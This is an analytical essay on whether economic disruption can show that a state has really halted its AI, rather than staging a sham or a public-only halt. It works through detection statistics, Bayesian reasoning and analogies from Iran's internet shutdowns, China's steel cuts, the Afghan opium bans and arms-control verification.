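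Failures are common at GitHub too. LeadDev's *What's gone wrong at GitHub?* (2026) reports 119 incidents in 2024, 26 of them major. From May 2025 to April 2026 there were 257, 48 of them major. The second total comes from an outside monitoring service, so some of the increase may reflect a different way of counting. GitHub's own reports list nine incidents for May 2026 and six for June, whereas the monitoring service counted 37 in February. If major outages occur at random at a rate of 48 a year, there is about a 60 per cent chance of at least one in the first week of a halt.

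Some failures reach well beyond AI and software companies. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. If the United States had begun a real halt on 18 July, an observer would have seen all this disruption the next day. None of it would have been due to the halt, and any smaller failures that the halt did cause would have been hard to find.

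Rapid growth makes it even harder to say what a normal week looks like. The number of commits (saved sets of changes to code) on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion a month in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. GitHub couldn't keep up with the traffic, and several of its services went down for more than seven hours.

Steady growth at that pace is about 20 per cent a month, or 4 per cent a week. Suppose programmers in the halting state produce 10 per cent of the world's commits, and a full halt cuts those commits in half. The worldwide total would fall by 5 per cent, but a week's growth elsewhere would make up most of that, so the observer would see a dip of about 1 per cent. The observer would do better to look only at programmers in the halting state, where a loss of half would be obvious.

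Smaller losses would be hard to see even there, because nobody knows how fast the number of commits would have grown without the halt. Over three months, it would have risen by about half at 15 per cent a month and nearly doubled at 25 per cent.

### How large a fall has to be

Suppose an observer counts the containers that the halting state's ports unload each working day. In normal times the count varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, so about two days in three are within 4 per cent of that level. Suppose also that daily variations are independent of each other, and that the observer knows the usual level almost exactly from a long, stable record. The observer wants to know whether the average over the n days since the halt is lower than usual.

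Averaging cancels out some of the noise, so the standard error of the average is

standard error = 4% ÷ √n

The standard error for five working days is 1.8 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the observer counts a change from normal as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 per cent. Chance alone produces a change that large one time in 20.

A halt that lowers the count by exactly 3.5 per cent would pass this test only about half the time, because noise is as likely to push the average up as down. To catch the fall four times in five, the observer needs it to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

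smallest detectable fall = (1.96 + 0.84) × 4% ÷ √n

With five days of data, the observer can detect a fall of 5.0 per cent or more. To detect a fall of 2 per cent, the observer needs n = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 2)², or about 31 working days.

If the industry with stockpiled work suddenly lost 10 per cent of its output, an observer would almost certainly notice in the first week. But stocks and returning staff spread the loss out, so it averages 2 per cent and ends in 20 working days, before the 31 days are up. If the industry's output were as noisy as the container count, an observer would have about a 60 per cent chance of detecting the loss, and only if they measured exactly those four weeks.

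A quiet result from such a weak test is also less informative. If a real halt lowers output by 2 per cent, the observer has only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting it in five days. A quiet week has probability 0.80 under a full halt and 0.95 under a sham, a likelihood ratio of 0.84. An observer who thought a full halt 20 per cent likely should lower that estimate only to about 17 per cent after a quiet week.

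Real data would usually be less convenient than the container count. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other figures the same.

| Situation | Smallest fall detectable in 5 working days | Working days needed to detect a 2% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent days, long baseline | 5.0% | 31 |
| Only five days of baseline | 7.1% | No number is enough |
| 20 measures tested at once | 6.9% | 60 |
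| Correlation of 0.5 between one day and the next | 7.5% | 93 |

With only five days of baseline, the observer doesn't know the normal level well enough, and no amount of later data can fix that. The third row concerns an observer who watches 20 independent measures and wants to avoid being misled by one that falls by chance. If each measure were tested at the usual 5 per cent level, at least one would give a false alarm 64 per cent of the time. Requiring stronger evidence from each measure solves that problem but misses more real falls.

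Correlation between days delays detection even more. A storm that closes a port on Monday may leave it short of workers on Tuesday, so two bad days in a row are weaker evidence than two separate ones. If the correlation halves with each further day between them, as in the last row, detecting a 2 per cent fall takes 93 working days, or more than four months. By then, many firms would have found substitutes.

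Observing for longer reduces random noise but makes a mistake about the trend in normal output more serious. Suppose normal output is growing by 0.1 per cent a working day and the observer assumes that it is flat. By the 31st day the assumed level is 3.1 per cent too low, and the average error over the 31 days is 1.6 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent over the first five. A real fall of 2 per cent over the 31 days would look like one of 0.4 per cent, well within the noise. If normal output were shrinking at the same rate, the observer would find a fall of 1.6 per cent even without a halt.

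### When rivals halt together

Economists usually deal with a drifting baseline by comparing the country with others that share its trends, as the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban did. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if the halting state would have followed the same trend as the comparison countries without the halt, and if the halt doesn't affect those countries.

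Suppose output falls by 6 per cent in a country that halts AI and by 2 per cent in a similar country that still has it. If a recession hit both equally, the halt accounts for the other 4 points. But if the second country has also halted and lost the same 4 points, output falls by 6 per cent in both, and comparing them would not reveal either halt.

The most useful statistical method, in its basic form, works best when one country halts alone, but few governments would agree to that. Many people, as well as Anthropic, want a joint halt because, as Fudan University notes, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind.

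Countries outside the agreement might not be a good comparison either. If the United States and China both switched off their AI services, firms elsewhere that rented those services would lose them too. Even if only one country halts, some of its customers may turn to foreign firms. If output then falls by 4 per cent in the halting state and rises by 1 per cent in a neighbour that gained the business, comparing the two gives an effect of 5 per cent, which is too high.

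A difference between two rivals that claim to have halted could still be useful. If hospital waits doubled in one and stayed the same in the other, the second might be cheating, or it might have depended less on AI or prepared better. Comparing occupations within one country would also still work, though it wouldn't remove the effect of a separate shock to one occupation, such as a new tax on phone services that affected call centres.

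The rivals could also plan the halt so that it leaves a comparison group. If one country switched off in March and the other in May, the first could be compared with the second during March and April. The second could then be compared with the first from May, provided that the first country's losses had settled by then. But the second country would have AI for two months while its rival did not. To keep that advantage small, both could switch off one industry at a time over a few weeks, with a public lottery deciding the order in each country. If the lottery picked banks in one country and ports in the other, the banks and ports that had switched off could briefly be compared with those abroad that still had AI.

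## How disruption could appear without a full halt

The argument's fourth premise was that a party would not or could not produce the disruption without halting. This premise can fail in three ways. A war or recession might cause the disruption while the government attributes it to a halt. The government might invent or exaggerate its losses. Or it might take AI away from the public while letting selected users keep it, so that the losses are real but the halt is only partial.

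### Damage with another cause

A state that announces a sham halt at the start of a recession doesn't have to cause any disruption itself. Hardly anyone has to know about the plan, because the recession hurts firms and households anyway. But the government can't choose which industries suffer or how long the recession lasts, and the disruption may not match what a loss of AI would cause. For example, fewer customers phone a bank in a recession, so waits on its helpline should get shorter. If the bank loses its AI, about as many customers phone as before, but they wait longer. A strike also makes waits longer, but usually in one industry and only until the two sides settle.

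Prices are easier to misread. In February 2016 the Chinese government said it would cut steelmaking capacity by as much as 13 per cent. The price of rebar, the steel bar used in reinforced concrete, rose from 1,910 yuan a tonne in December 2015 to as much as 3,150 yuan by late April, according to Steel Technology's *China Bid To End Steel Glut Failing As Rally Revives Idled Mills* (2016). Shanghai Daily's *China's steel output gains in 2016* puts the increase for the year at 77 per cent. China's steel output also rose that year, by 1.2 per cent to 808.4 million tonnes, though an observer of prices might have concluded that the country was making much less steel.

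Steel Technology attributes the rally to traders who expected supply to fall. Idle mills then restarted because prices had risen. OECD's *Steel Market Developments (Q2 2017)* (2017) adds that government stimulus increased construction and therefore demand for steel. Prices rose again in early 2017, when the government had said only that it intended to close some substandard furnaces by the end of June.

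The observer can guard against this mistake by measuring quantities as well as prices. If translators in the halting state charge more per page and translate fewer pages, the supply of translation has probably shrunk. If they charge more and translate more, customers must want more translation, which a loss of AI wouldn't explain.

A trader who expects a steel shortage in June can buy steel in April and store it, which raises the price before anything has happened. Most AI services, such as answering phone calls, can't be stored, so their prices should respond less to a mere announcement. This helps an observer distinguish an actual disruption from an expected one.

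A war is harder to allow for than a market rally. Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026) reports that Iran's government cut most of the country off from the global internet on 28 February 2026, roughly an hour after the first American and Israeli strikes. Comparing the weeks before and after would measure the combined effects of the war and the internet shutdown. A deputy labour minister said in April that the war had cost a million jobs. *Women Bear The Brunt Of Iran's Internet Blackout* reports that a vice-president said that month that the internet cuts had severely restricted women's informal work. The two statements could cover some of the same jobs.

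Looking at individual industries helps a little. Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* gives estimates that the attacks cost the electricity industry $243 million and housing $72 million. Neither industry depends much on Instagram. People who sell clothes through Instagram are more likely to have lost money because of the shutdown, although they can't sell much during a power cut either. If a country announced an AI halt in the middle of a war, an observer should give its total job losses very little weight as evidence that the halt is real.

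### Invented or exaggerated losses

A government can easily print false reports, but many people will know they are false. If state newspapers say that hospital waits have tripled, patients can compare that with their own waits. The government also needs editors, hospital managers and statisticians to cooperate, and an outside check would expose the false reports.

Exaggeration is safer because it can start from something true. Greenpeace East Asia's *Despite claims of cuts, China sees steel operating capacity increase in 2016* (2017) reports that China's steel industry cut 85 million tonnes of capacity in 2016, well above its target, but that 73 per cent of this was already idle. Mills that restarted or opened that year added more capacity than the closure of working mills removed, so operating capacity rose by 36.5 million tonnes. Custeel, the consultancy that did the research, later raised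 concerns about inaccuracies in the report.

Analysts at the consultancy CRU disputed the net increase. In *Chinese steelmaking capacity reduced in 2016 not increased*, Bai and Butterworth argued that a mill that closes for a year and reopens was part of China's capacity all along, and they estimated that total capacity fell by about 60 million tonnes. They counted 67 million tonnes of government-ordered cuts, of which perhaps 44 million were idle. But both sets of figures imply that about 23 million tonnes of working capacity closed, less than 3 per cent of what China produced that year. According to AIST's *China Exceeds 2016 Capacity Cut Target, But Much More Remains* (2017), one Beijing consultant told Reuters that the cuts had changed how production was distributed but not the total.

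A government could do something similar with AI by announcing that it had switched off 100,000 chips when 73,000 of them had no work to do. This would be a good reason not to accept a count of chips as proof. It is less of a problem for the argument from disruption, because switching off idle chips would leave services running as usual, and the observer would notice. The comparison is a little unfair to China, which had promised to cut capacity, not output.

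Exaggerated losses are hardest to detect when honest estimates already disagree. One Iranian industry official put the damage to the digital economy at about $1 billion over the first 50 days of the shutdown, or $20 million a day, but also gave a daily figure of $30–35 million, according to Euronews. At a meeting of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, another official estimated $30–40 million a day in direct losses and up to $80 million with indirect ones, according to Factnameh's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). An industry study in bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* gives a range of $16.6–44.3 million and says that transaction volumes fell by 70 per cent, whereas Shafaq News reports that transactions fell by 7.86 per cent. These sources probably counted different businesses and different kinds of loss. A government that wanted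 to look badly damaged could publicise the highest estimate without having to invent one.

Automatic measurements can mislead too. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) examined daily scans that count the devices responding from Iranian internet addresses. The count was about 935,000 before the shutdowns and rose to about 3.3 million after each one ended. Most of these devices didn't exist. Equipment at Iran's international gateway was replying for addresses that had no device. The same false replies made the count rise sevenfold in the middle of the second shutdown, when hardly any more of the country could be reached. An observer of an AI halt should therefore give a service real work to do, since a reply alone doesn't show that a working model is behind it.

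### Why it is expensive to stage failures everywhere

Suppose, using invented figures, that a full halt would cost a state $100 million a day in lost output and services. The public and ordinary firms would bear $90 million of this, and the government, the army and the AI developers would bear the rest. A state running a sham halt loses nothing, and because its economy looks suspiciously healthy, it decides to stage some failures.

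A state that had not fully halted its AI might order one firm in five to serve its customers slowly. If those firms were typical, the slowdown would cost about $18 million a day. But an observer who phones the same 50 AI-dependent firms every week would find about ten slow ones, whereas a full halt should slow nearly all of them. To pass this check without knowing which firms the observer phones, the state would have to slow almost every firm, and the cost would approach $90 million a day.

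A call centre could fake disruption without paying for extra clerks by keeping callers waiting for 25 minutes and then letting the AI answer as usual. But the callers would still lose their time, and the absence of job adverts for clerks would look odd. Thousands of managers would also have to obey an order that drove away their customers, and keep quiet about it for months. In a real halt, nobody has to give or conceal such an order, because the services fail without one.

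A state willing to lose nearly $90 million a day could more easily run a public-only halt than fake the disruption. The failures would then be real, and firms would advertise for clerks because they needed them. The state would save $10 million a day compared with a full halt, and its army and laboratories would keep their AI, which may be worth much more to it than the money.

The observer would see almost the same losses from a full halt as from a halt that affects only the public. The public loses $90 million whether or not the army has AI. A full halt would add $10 million in losses, of which perhaps $2 million would be visible, in places like visa offices. Visible losses would then be $92 million in a full halt and $90 million in a public-only halt. To tell the two apart by size, the observer would need to know in advance, to within about 2 per cent, how much visible damage a full halt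 would do, and nobody could know this because a full halt has never happened.

Greater dependence on AI wouldn't make a full halt easier to tell from a public-only one. If every figure doubled, staging failures across the whole economy would cost nearly $180 million a day, which might well deter a sham. But visible losses would be $184 million under a full halt and $180 million under a public-only one, still a difference of about 2 per cent. So disruption is a far better test for a sham halt than for a public-only one.

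### A small public-only halt: China's exam season

Chinese AI companies run something like a public-only halt for a few days each June. While millions of students sit the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, the companies suspend features that could help them cheat. In 2025 they restricted photo recognition in Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao during exam hours from 7 to 10 June, as Ding reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (2025). For 2026, Doubao's customer service said that the app would stay available but would stop solving problems from photos, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026).

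According to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025), some photo recognition functions still worked, but the chatbots declined to answer questions that came with photos. The companies had withheld a service from the public without switching off the systems that provided it. Anyone with the app could confirm the refusal by uploading a photo. But a foreign user who got the same refusal during a national halt couldn't tell whether the model was off or still running for someone else.

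The economic effects were too small to be much use as evidence. Mothership mentions that the restrictions inadvertently affected some university students, who presumably had to wait until the evening. Halting one feature for a few hours a day is also weak evidence of what happens over months, when firms run out of workarounds and start asking for exemptions. The companies had no reason to mislead anyone about what they had switched off.

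### Iran's internet for approved users

Iran's shutdowns in 2026 lasted much longer, and the government twice had to decide who would be exempt. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the authorities at first cut almost everything, including the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give officials unfiltered access. By 16 January they were reconnecting newsrooms and selected businesses. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) concludes that the total blackout was too expensive to sustain, so the state moved to a "whitelist", which blocks everyone except approved users and services.

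The second shutdown had exemptions from its early weeks and lasted 86 days by Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's count, while the near-total blackout lasted about eight days. This difference is what one would expect if exemptions make a shutdown easier to bear. But economic cost may not be the only reason for it, since the government had crushed the protests by late January and the second shutdown accompanied a war.

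Euronews describes a tiered system of exemptions. Senior officials and some journalists had unfiltered access. Below them, registered companies, lawyers, academics and doctors could buy "Internet Pro", which usually gave access to no more than ten foreign platforms. Everyone else had only the domestic network or paid about 12 times as much per gigabyte for VPN access. ASL19's *From Blackout to Whitelist* (2026) argues that Internet Pro let the government prolong the shutdown without paralysing the economy.

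Even with these exemptions, the damage was severe. Informal traders who sold through Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram suffered most, and Digikala, one of Iran's largest online shops, laid off staff. An economist told DW that online businesses had lost an estimated 50 to 90 per cent of their revenue. Someone who saw only these losses could easily have thought the whole country was offline.

Researchers found the exempt users mainly because those users kept posting in public. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) reports that 64 of the 97 verified, Iran-based X accounts it followed posted between 8 and 18 January. The count doesn't show how common such access was, because ASL19 started from a website that tracks accounts with access during shutdowns. In March a government spokeswoman confirmed the whitelist and said it favoured people "who can better deliver the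 message".

Users exempted from an AI shutdown might be much harder to notice than those exempted from Iran's internet shutdown. Iran's government wanted its supporters to reach foreign audiences, while an army that had secretly kept its AI would want no attention at all. Aceto and colleagues consider selective internet access hard to detect from abroad, even though Iran's international traffic passes through a central gateway that outsiders can probe. A model running in a domestic data centre could be harder still to detect, because it need not send anything across the border. The economic losses from a full AI halt could also be larger and more widespread, because it would disrupt domestic services directly, while Iran's domestic network worked for most of the shutdown.

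Iran's experience suggests two things to look for, the first of which is firms that suffer less than their competitors. In the invented example, a state that exempted firms responsible for $30 million of the public's $90 million in losses would cut its own costs by a third. But a third of the expected failures would be missing, which an observer is much more likely to notice than a 2 per cent gap. A cheating state therefore has to keep its list of exemptions short to be convincing, and Iran's list grew under pressure from the people left off it. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that the government gave the special SIM cards to more professions as the shutdown went on.

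A partial halt could also produce a black market in AI access. Payande (2026), in *The price of access*, interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran and found people selling custom connections to the open internet for up to 40 or 50 times the pre-war price per gigabyte. He thought, from how these connections worked, that they might run through a small number of controlled gateways. If people in a country that had supposedly halted AI were buying access to a powerful domestic model, somebody must still be running it. An observer would have to rule out foreign services and private copies of open-weight models, which people could also sell.

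### Who pays and who profits

The calculations so far treat the halting state as a single party that bears all of its losses, and Afghanistan's opium bans show why this can be a mistake. The Taliban banned poppy growing in July 2000, and the harvest fell from 3,276 tonnes that year to 185 tonnes in 2001. Dawn reports that the price farmers received for fresh opium rose from $30 to $301 a kilogram.

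At those prices the harvest was worth about $98 million in 2000 and $56 million in 2001, so farmers as a group lost about $42 million in sales. Anyone who had opium in store gained $271 on each kilogram. A stock of about 157 tonnes, less than 5 per cent of the 2000 harvest, would have gained as much as all the farmers lost. (This is a rough calculation, because stored opium is dry and sells at a different price, and selling a lot of it would push the price down.)

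UN experts suspected that this was the purpose. Their report, which the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 May 2001 from the Secretary-General* (2001) transmitted to the Security Council, questioned whether the ban was sincere. According to press coverage archived by Global Policy Forum, the experts argued that a sincere Taliban would have destroyed the existing stocks, and suggested that it had stopped production only to keep prices from collapsing. Another article in the archive quotes the head of the Taliban's drug control commission as saying that the ban had put "our people and our farmers through immense difficulties". Both could be right, because the farmers' suffering was genuine but wasn't evidence about the motives of people who might have profited from the ban.

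The stocks also protected buyers. Pino Arlacchi told a UN meeting that large surpluses from the previous two harvests had limited the effect on heroin markets (*Opening Remarks of Pino Arlacchi*). Something similar happened after the Taliban's second ban, in April 2022. Production fell from 6,200 tonnes in 2022 to 296 tonnes in 2025, but KabulNow (2026) quotes a UN estimate that stocks could last until the end of 2026. Opium cost $570 a kilogram in 2025, about five times the average before the ban, according to ReliefWeb. UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) found that farmers' income from opium was at historic lows. Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban* describes large stocks held by the biggest traders in Helmand and Kandahar, southern provinces where the authorities enforced the ban thoroughly.

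In a public-only halt, a firm that keeps its AI can profit from the shortage. If its competitors need three weeks to assess an insurance claim and it needs a minute, it can raise its prices and still win their customers. If the ministers who ordered the halt own shares in that firm, they may make money while the country loses billions. The separating condition should therefore use the losses and gains of the people who make the decision. An observer who uses the whole country's losses instead could wrongly conclude that the ministers made a sacrifice.

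The opium bans differ from a public-only halt because farmers did stop growing poppies almost everywhere, as surveys confirmed. The dispute in 2001 was about why the Taliban had imposed the ban, not whether it had. Stocks of opium also run out eventually, whereas a firm with secret access to AI could use it for as long as its chips lasted.

### Signs that could tell the cases apart

The table compares what an observer should expect under a full halt and under each of the three alternatives. In the columns for a recession and for invented losses, AI is still running as before.

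| What to check | Full halt | Recession credited to a halt | Invented losses | Public-only halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that suffer | Those that relied on AI | Those that sell things people can postpone buying | Those in the reports | Those that relied on AI |
| Waits at helplines | Longer | Shorter | Unchanged | Longer |
| Adverts for replacement clerks | More | Fewer | Unchanged | More |
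| Well-connected firms | Suffer like their competitors | Suffer like their competitors | Unaffected | May keep working and gain customers |
| Military and research work | Slower | Little change at first | Unchanged | Little change |

Ordinary customers and job-seekers can supply the evidence in the first three rows, which is enough to identify most shams. But a full halt and a public-only halt look the same in those rows and differ only in the last two. A careful cheat could remove the difference among firms by exempting none of them from the halt. Only the soldiers, officials and researchers who kept their AI would then have to stay silent, and such people are used to keeping secrets. The cheat could continue the deception for as long as the public tolerated the losses.

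That leaves military and research work. Outsiders can't see most of it, but some research is public. Suppose a state laboratory used to publish fixes for 40 software flaws a month, and AI raised that to 200. If it still published 200 a month well after the halt, with no large increase in staff and no backlog of finished fixes to release, it would almost certainly still have AI. If the number fell to 40, the laboratory might have lost its AI, or it might be keeping the other 160 fixes to itself. It would lose very little by holding them back, so a drop in published research is weak evidence that the halt is full.

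## Whether greater dependence makes a halt easier to verify

Greater dependence on AI makes a sham halt much easier to detect, because a country that relies on AI can hardly lose it without people noticing. Greater dependence barely helps an observer tell a full halt from one that stops only public AI services. It also makes halting more economically damaging, so the country whose halt would be easiest to check may be the least willing to halt.

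### What the observer learns at high and low dependence

Suppose an observer initially gives a full halt a probability of 0.4, a public-only halt 0.3 and a sham 0.3. If the country depends heavily on AI, the observer expects strong disruption within a month with probability 0.9 under a full halt, 0.8 under a public-only halt and 0.05 under a sham. If the country depends on AI only a little, these probabilities are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05. All these numbers are illustrative.

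The observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what it saw under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products. If it sees disruption in the dependent country, the products are 0.36 for a full halt, 0.24 for a public-only halt and 0.015 for a sham. They add up to 0.615, so the probability of a full halt is 0.36 ÷ 0.615, or 0.59. The other results follow the same way (rows may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding).

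| | Full halt | Public-only halt | Sham halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High dependence, disruption | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| High dependence, no disruption | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Low dependence, disruption | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Low dependence, no disruption | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The two rows with disruption are nearly the same, so dependence matters mainly when there is no disruption. A quiet month raises the probability of a sham from 0.30 to 0.74 in the dependent country, but only to 0.36 in the less dependent one. The less dependent country would also have a quiet month 79 per cent of the time, so the observer would usually get the least informative result in the table.

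Suppose the observer only has to say whether the halt is a sham. Without watching either country, it would say no and be right 70 per cent of the time. Watching the dependent country would raise its accuracy to about 88 per cent. Watching the other country wouldn't improve its accuracy, because even after a month without disruption, a sham is less likely than the other two possibilities combined.

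Dependence is much less useful for distinguishing a full halt from a public-only one. If the observer sets aside the possibility of a sham, the chance that a halt is full starts at 57 per cent. Seeing disruption raises it to 60 per cent in the dependent country and 62 per cent in the other.

Dependence could also make a sham halt look more real, because a country that relies on AI suffers more from ordinary AI outages. If dependence raised the chance of strong disruption under a sham from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability of a sham after such disruption would be 0.09 instead of 0.02. A month without strong disruption would still raise the probability of a sham to 0.71.

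When dependence is low, a lack of economic disruption can be weak evidence against a shutdown, as a small shutdown in June 2026 shows. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company disabled both for all its customers and left its other models running. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had been out for only three days. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026). Few firms could have come to rely on a model in three days, and those that had could return to an older one, so an observer had no reason to expect signs of the shutdown in the wider economy.

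### Many symptoms with one cause

An observer might hope to tell whether a halt is real by watching many indicators at once, such as helpline waits, ship queues and delays to insurance claims. Suppose each has a 0.8 probability of getting clearly worse within a month under a full halt and 0.1 under a sham, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8 if it does. If all three get worse, multiplying their ratios gives 512. An observer who started with odds of 4:3 in favor of a full halt would then conclude that it was nearly 700 times as likely as a sham.

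That would be a mistake if the indicators share a cause. Suppose that each month there is an 8 per cent chance of a big cyberattack or power cut that makes all three worse, and that in other months each has only a 2 per cent chance of getting worse. Without a halt, each indicator still gets worse in about 10 per cent of months. But all three get worse together in about 8 per cent of months, not the 0.1 per cent that multiplying would give. If all three get worse together with probability 0.7 under a full halt, the correct ratio is about 9. A full halt is then about 12 times as likely as a sham, and the second and third indicators have added almost nothing to the first.

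The observer can judge the evidence better by checking whether there was a cyberattack or a power cut. If there was neither, three failures at once would be extremely unlikely under a sham. But there may be a shared cause that the observer hasn't thought of, such as a secret government order to slow everything down. Even a 1 per cent chance of one would limit the likelihood ratio to about 70, however many indicators the observer added.

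The same mistake can make a public-only halt look like a full one. In the dependent country, strong disruption has probability 0.9 under a full halt and 0.8 under a public-only one, a ratio of 1.125. An observer who saw ten services fail and applied that ratio once for each would get a combined ratio of 3.2 and think a full halt about 81 per cent likely, if it had already ruled out a sham. But the ten services fail because the public has lost its AI, which is true in both cases. The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 comes from the government's own services, so the observer can't count it again for every private helpline.

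Checking more helplines therefore won't help, but evidence with a different weakness might. Baker and colleagues argue for combining verification methods so that they make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding any AI that is still running. After disruption in the dependent country, an inspection that finds nothing raises the probability of a full halt from 0.59 to about 0.74. One such inspection distinguishes a full halt from a partial one better than any number of unanswered phones, because inspectors can look in places that the public economy doesn't reach.

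### The temptation to cheat also grows

Dependence affects what governments want to do as well as what observers can see. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but be unable to do so in practice because it has no replacement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a 2028 scenario in which countries remove AI from their critical infrastructure after it has destabilised energy systems. Public services get worse and unrest grows. The playbook's estimate of $2.26 trillion in damage covers three months of blackouts, not the loss of the AI.

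A government under that kind of pressure may cheat, or may simply give up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a way to think about how good monitoring has to be to prevent cheating. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal deters cheating if

R × [p + d × (1 − p)] ≥ p × G − e

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitor catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, e is the cost of trying, and R is the reward for keeping to the deal. The cheat loses R if the monitor catches it. It also loses R if it succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then learns of the new weapons.

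Suppose p is 0.1, G is 60, e is 1 and R is 10. The left side is then 1 + 9d and the right side is 5, so the monitor has to catch at least 44 per cent of attempts.

Coe and Vaynman have weapons in mind, which cost money, whereas AI that works in banks and ports earns it. If the cheat gained 3 in each period instead of spending 1, the right side would be 9 and the monitor would have to catch 89 per cent of attempts. Greater dependence makes a sham easier to catch, but also raises the share of shams the observer has to catch.

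In the earlier example, an observer who treated every quiet month as cheating would catch 95 per cent of shams, which is enough. But the observer would also wrongly accuse 10 per cent of honest states that were highly dependent on AI, and 70 per cent of those that weren't. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that keeps its promise may be punished anyway.

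The same rule would catch only 20 per cent of public-only halts in a dependent country. A state that halts only its public AI gains less from its hidden AI, because its banks and ports no longer have AI. The monitor might therefore need to catch only 44 per cent of such halts, but economic evidence would still fall well short of that.

Both firms and governments might cheat on a halt. In a country that depends on AI, thousands of firms would profit from secretly keeping a model running while their competitors went without. A sincere government might fail to stop them all, and an observer who found a few hundred of them could wrongly conclude that the government was only pretending to halt. The more a country depends on AI, the more its government would have to police its own firms.

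Much of the harm from the disruption would fall on patients and benefit claimants, although the evidence is meant for a foreign government. A halt may be worth some of that harm, but the government halting its AI has little reason to leave hospitals short of staff once the foreign government believes that the public has lost access to AI.

### What disruption shows a rival

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can deter cheating, but it can also expose weaknesses that the monitoring state may prefer to exploit rather than keep to the deal. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes unsafe. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states go on arming.

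Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If they had, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

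Iraq's case was more dangerous. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and inspections could have revealed how to get past his guards. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

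A halt could expose a country in a similar way. If its ports recover in two days, its hospitals in two weeks and its tax office not at all, a rival learns which services have backups. The rival could time a military move for when the ports are slowest. It can't attack AI systems that are already off, but it could attack the weakest services after the AI comes back. The country can avoid some of this exposure by hiding failures at its power stations and hospitals, but an observer might then mistake its secrecy for cheating, as American officials did with Iraq.

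The negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty got around a similar problem in the 1980s. The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", but the two sides settled on narrower ones after it realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The United States also devised a sensor for a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The parties to an AI halt could likewise agree to let outsiders measure a short list of services that rely heavily on AI and matter little in a war. Parking appeals and tax refunds would be better choices than ambulance dispatch. The list would have to be long enough, or change often enough, that a state couldn't fake a halt just by sabotaging the services on it.

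Coe and Vaynman also mention that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to work out which lorries were meant for the army, but everyone would have lost the use of lorries. A full AI halt would also spare inspectors from separating military from civilian uses, because any working AI service would be a violation. But everyone would lose the use of AI, and that loss grows with dependence. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma for states, which want to restrain a technology's military uses but keep its valuable civilian ones. A total ban would probably work less well for AI than for lorries, because an army has to drive its lorries on roads but can use AI inside a building.

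### When one rival depends on AI more than the other

Two rival states are unlikely to depend equally on AI. Suppose a halt costs one state $80 billion a month and its rival $20 billion, and each values the other's halt at $60 billion a month. The more dependent state would lose $20 billion a month by joining the halt, while its rival would gain $40 billion. If the rival paid it $30 billion a month, each would gain $10 billion a month. But a state paid for its losses has a reason to exaggerate them.

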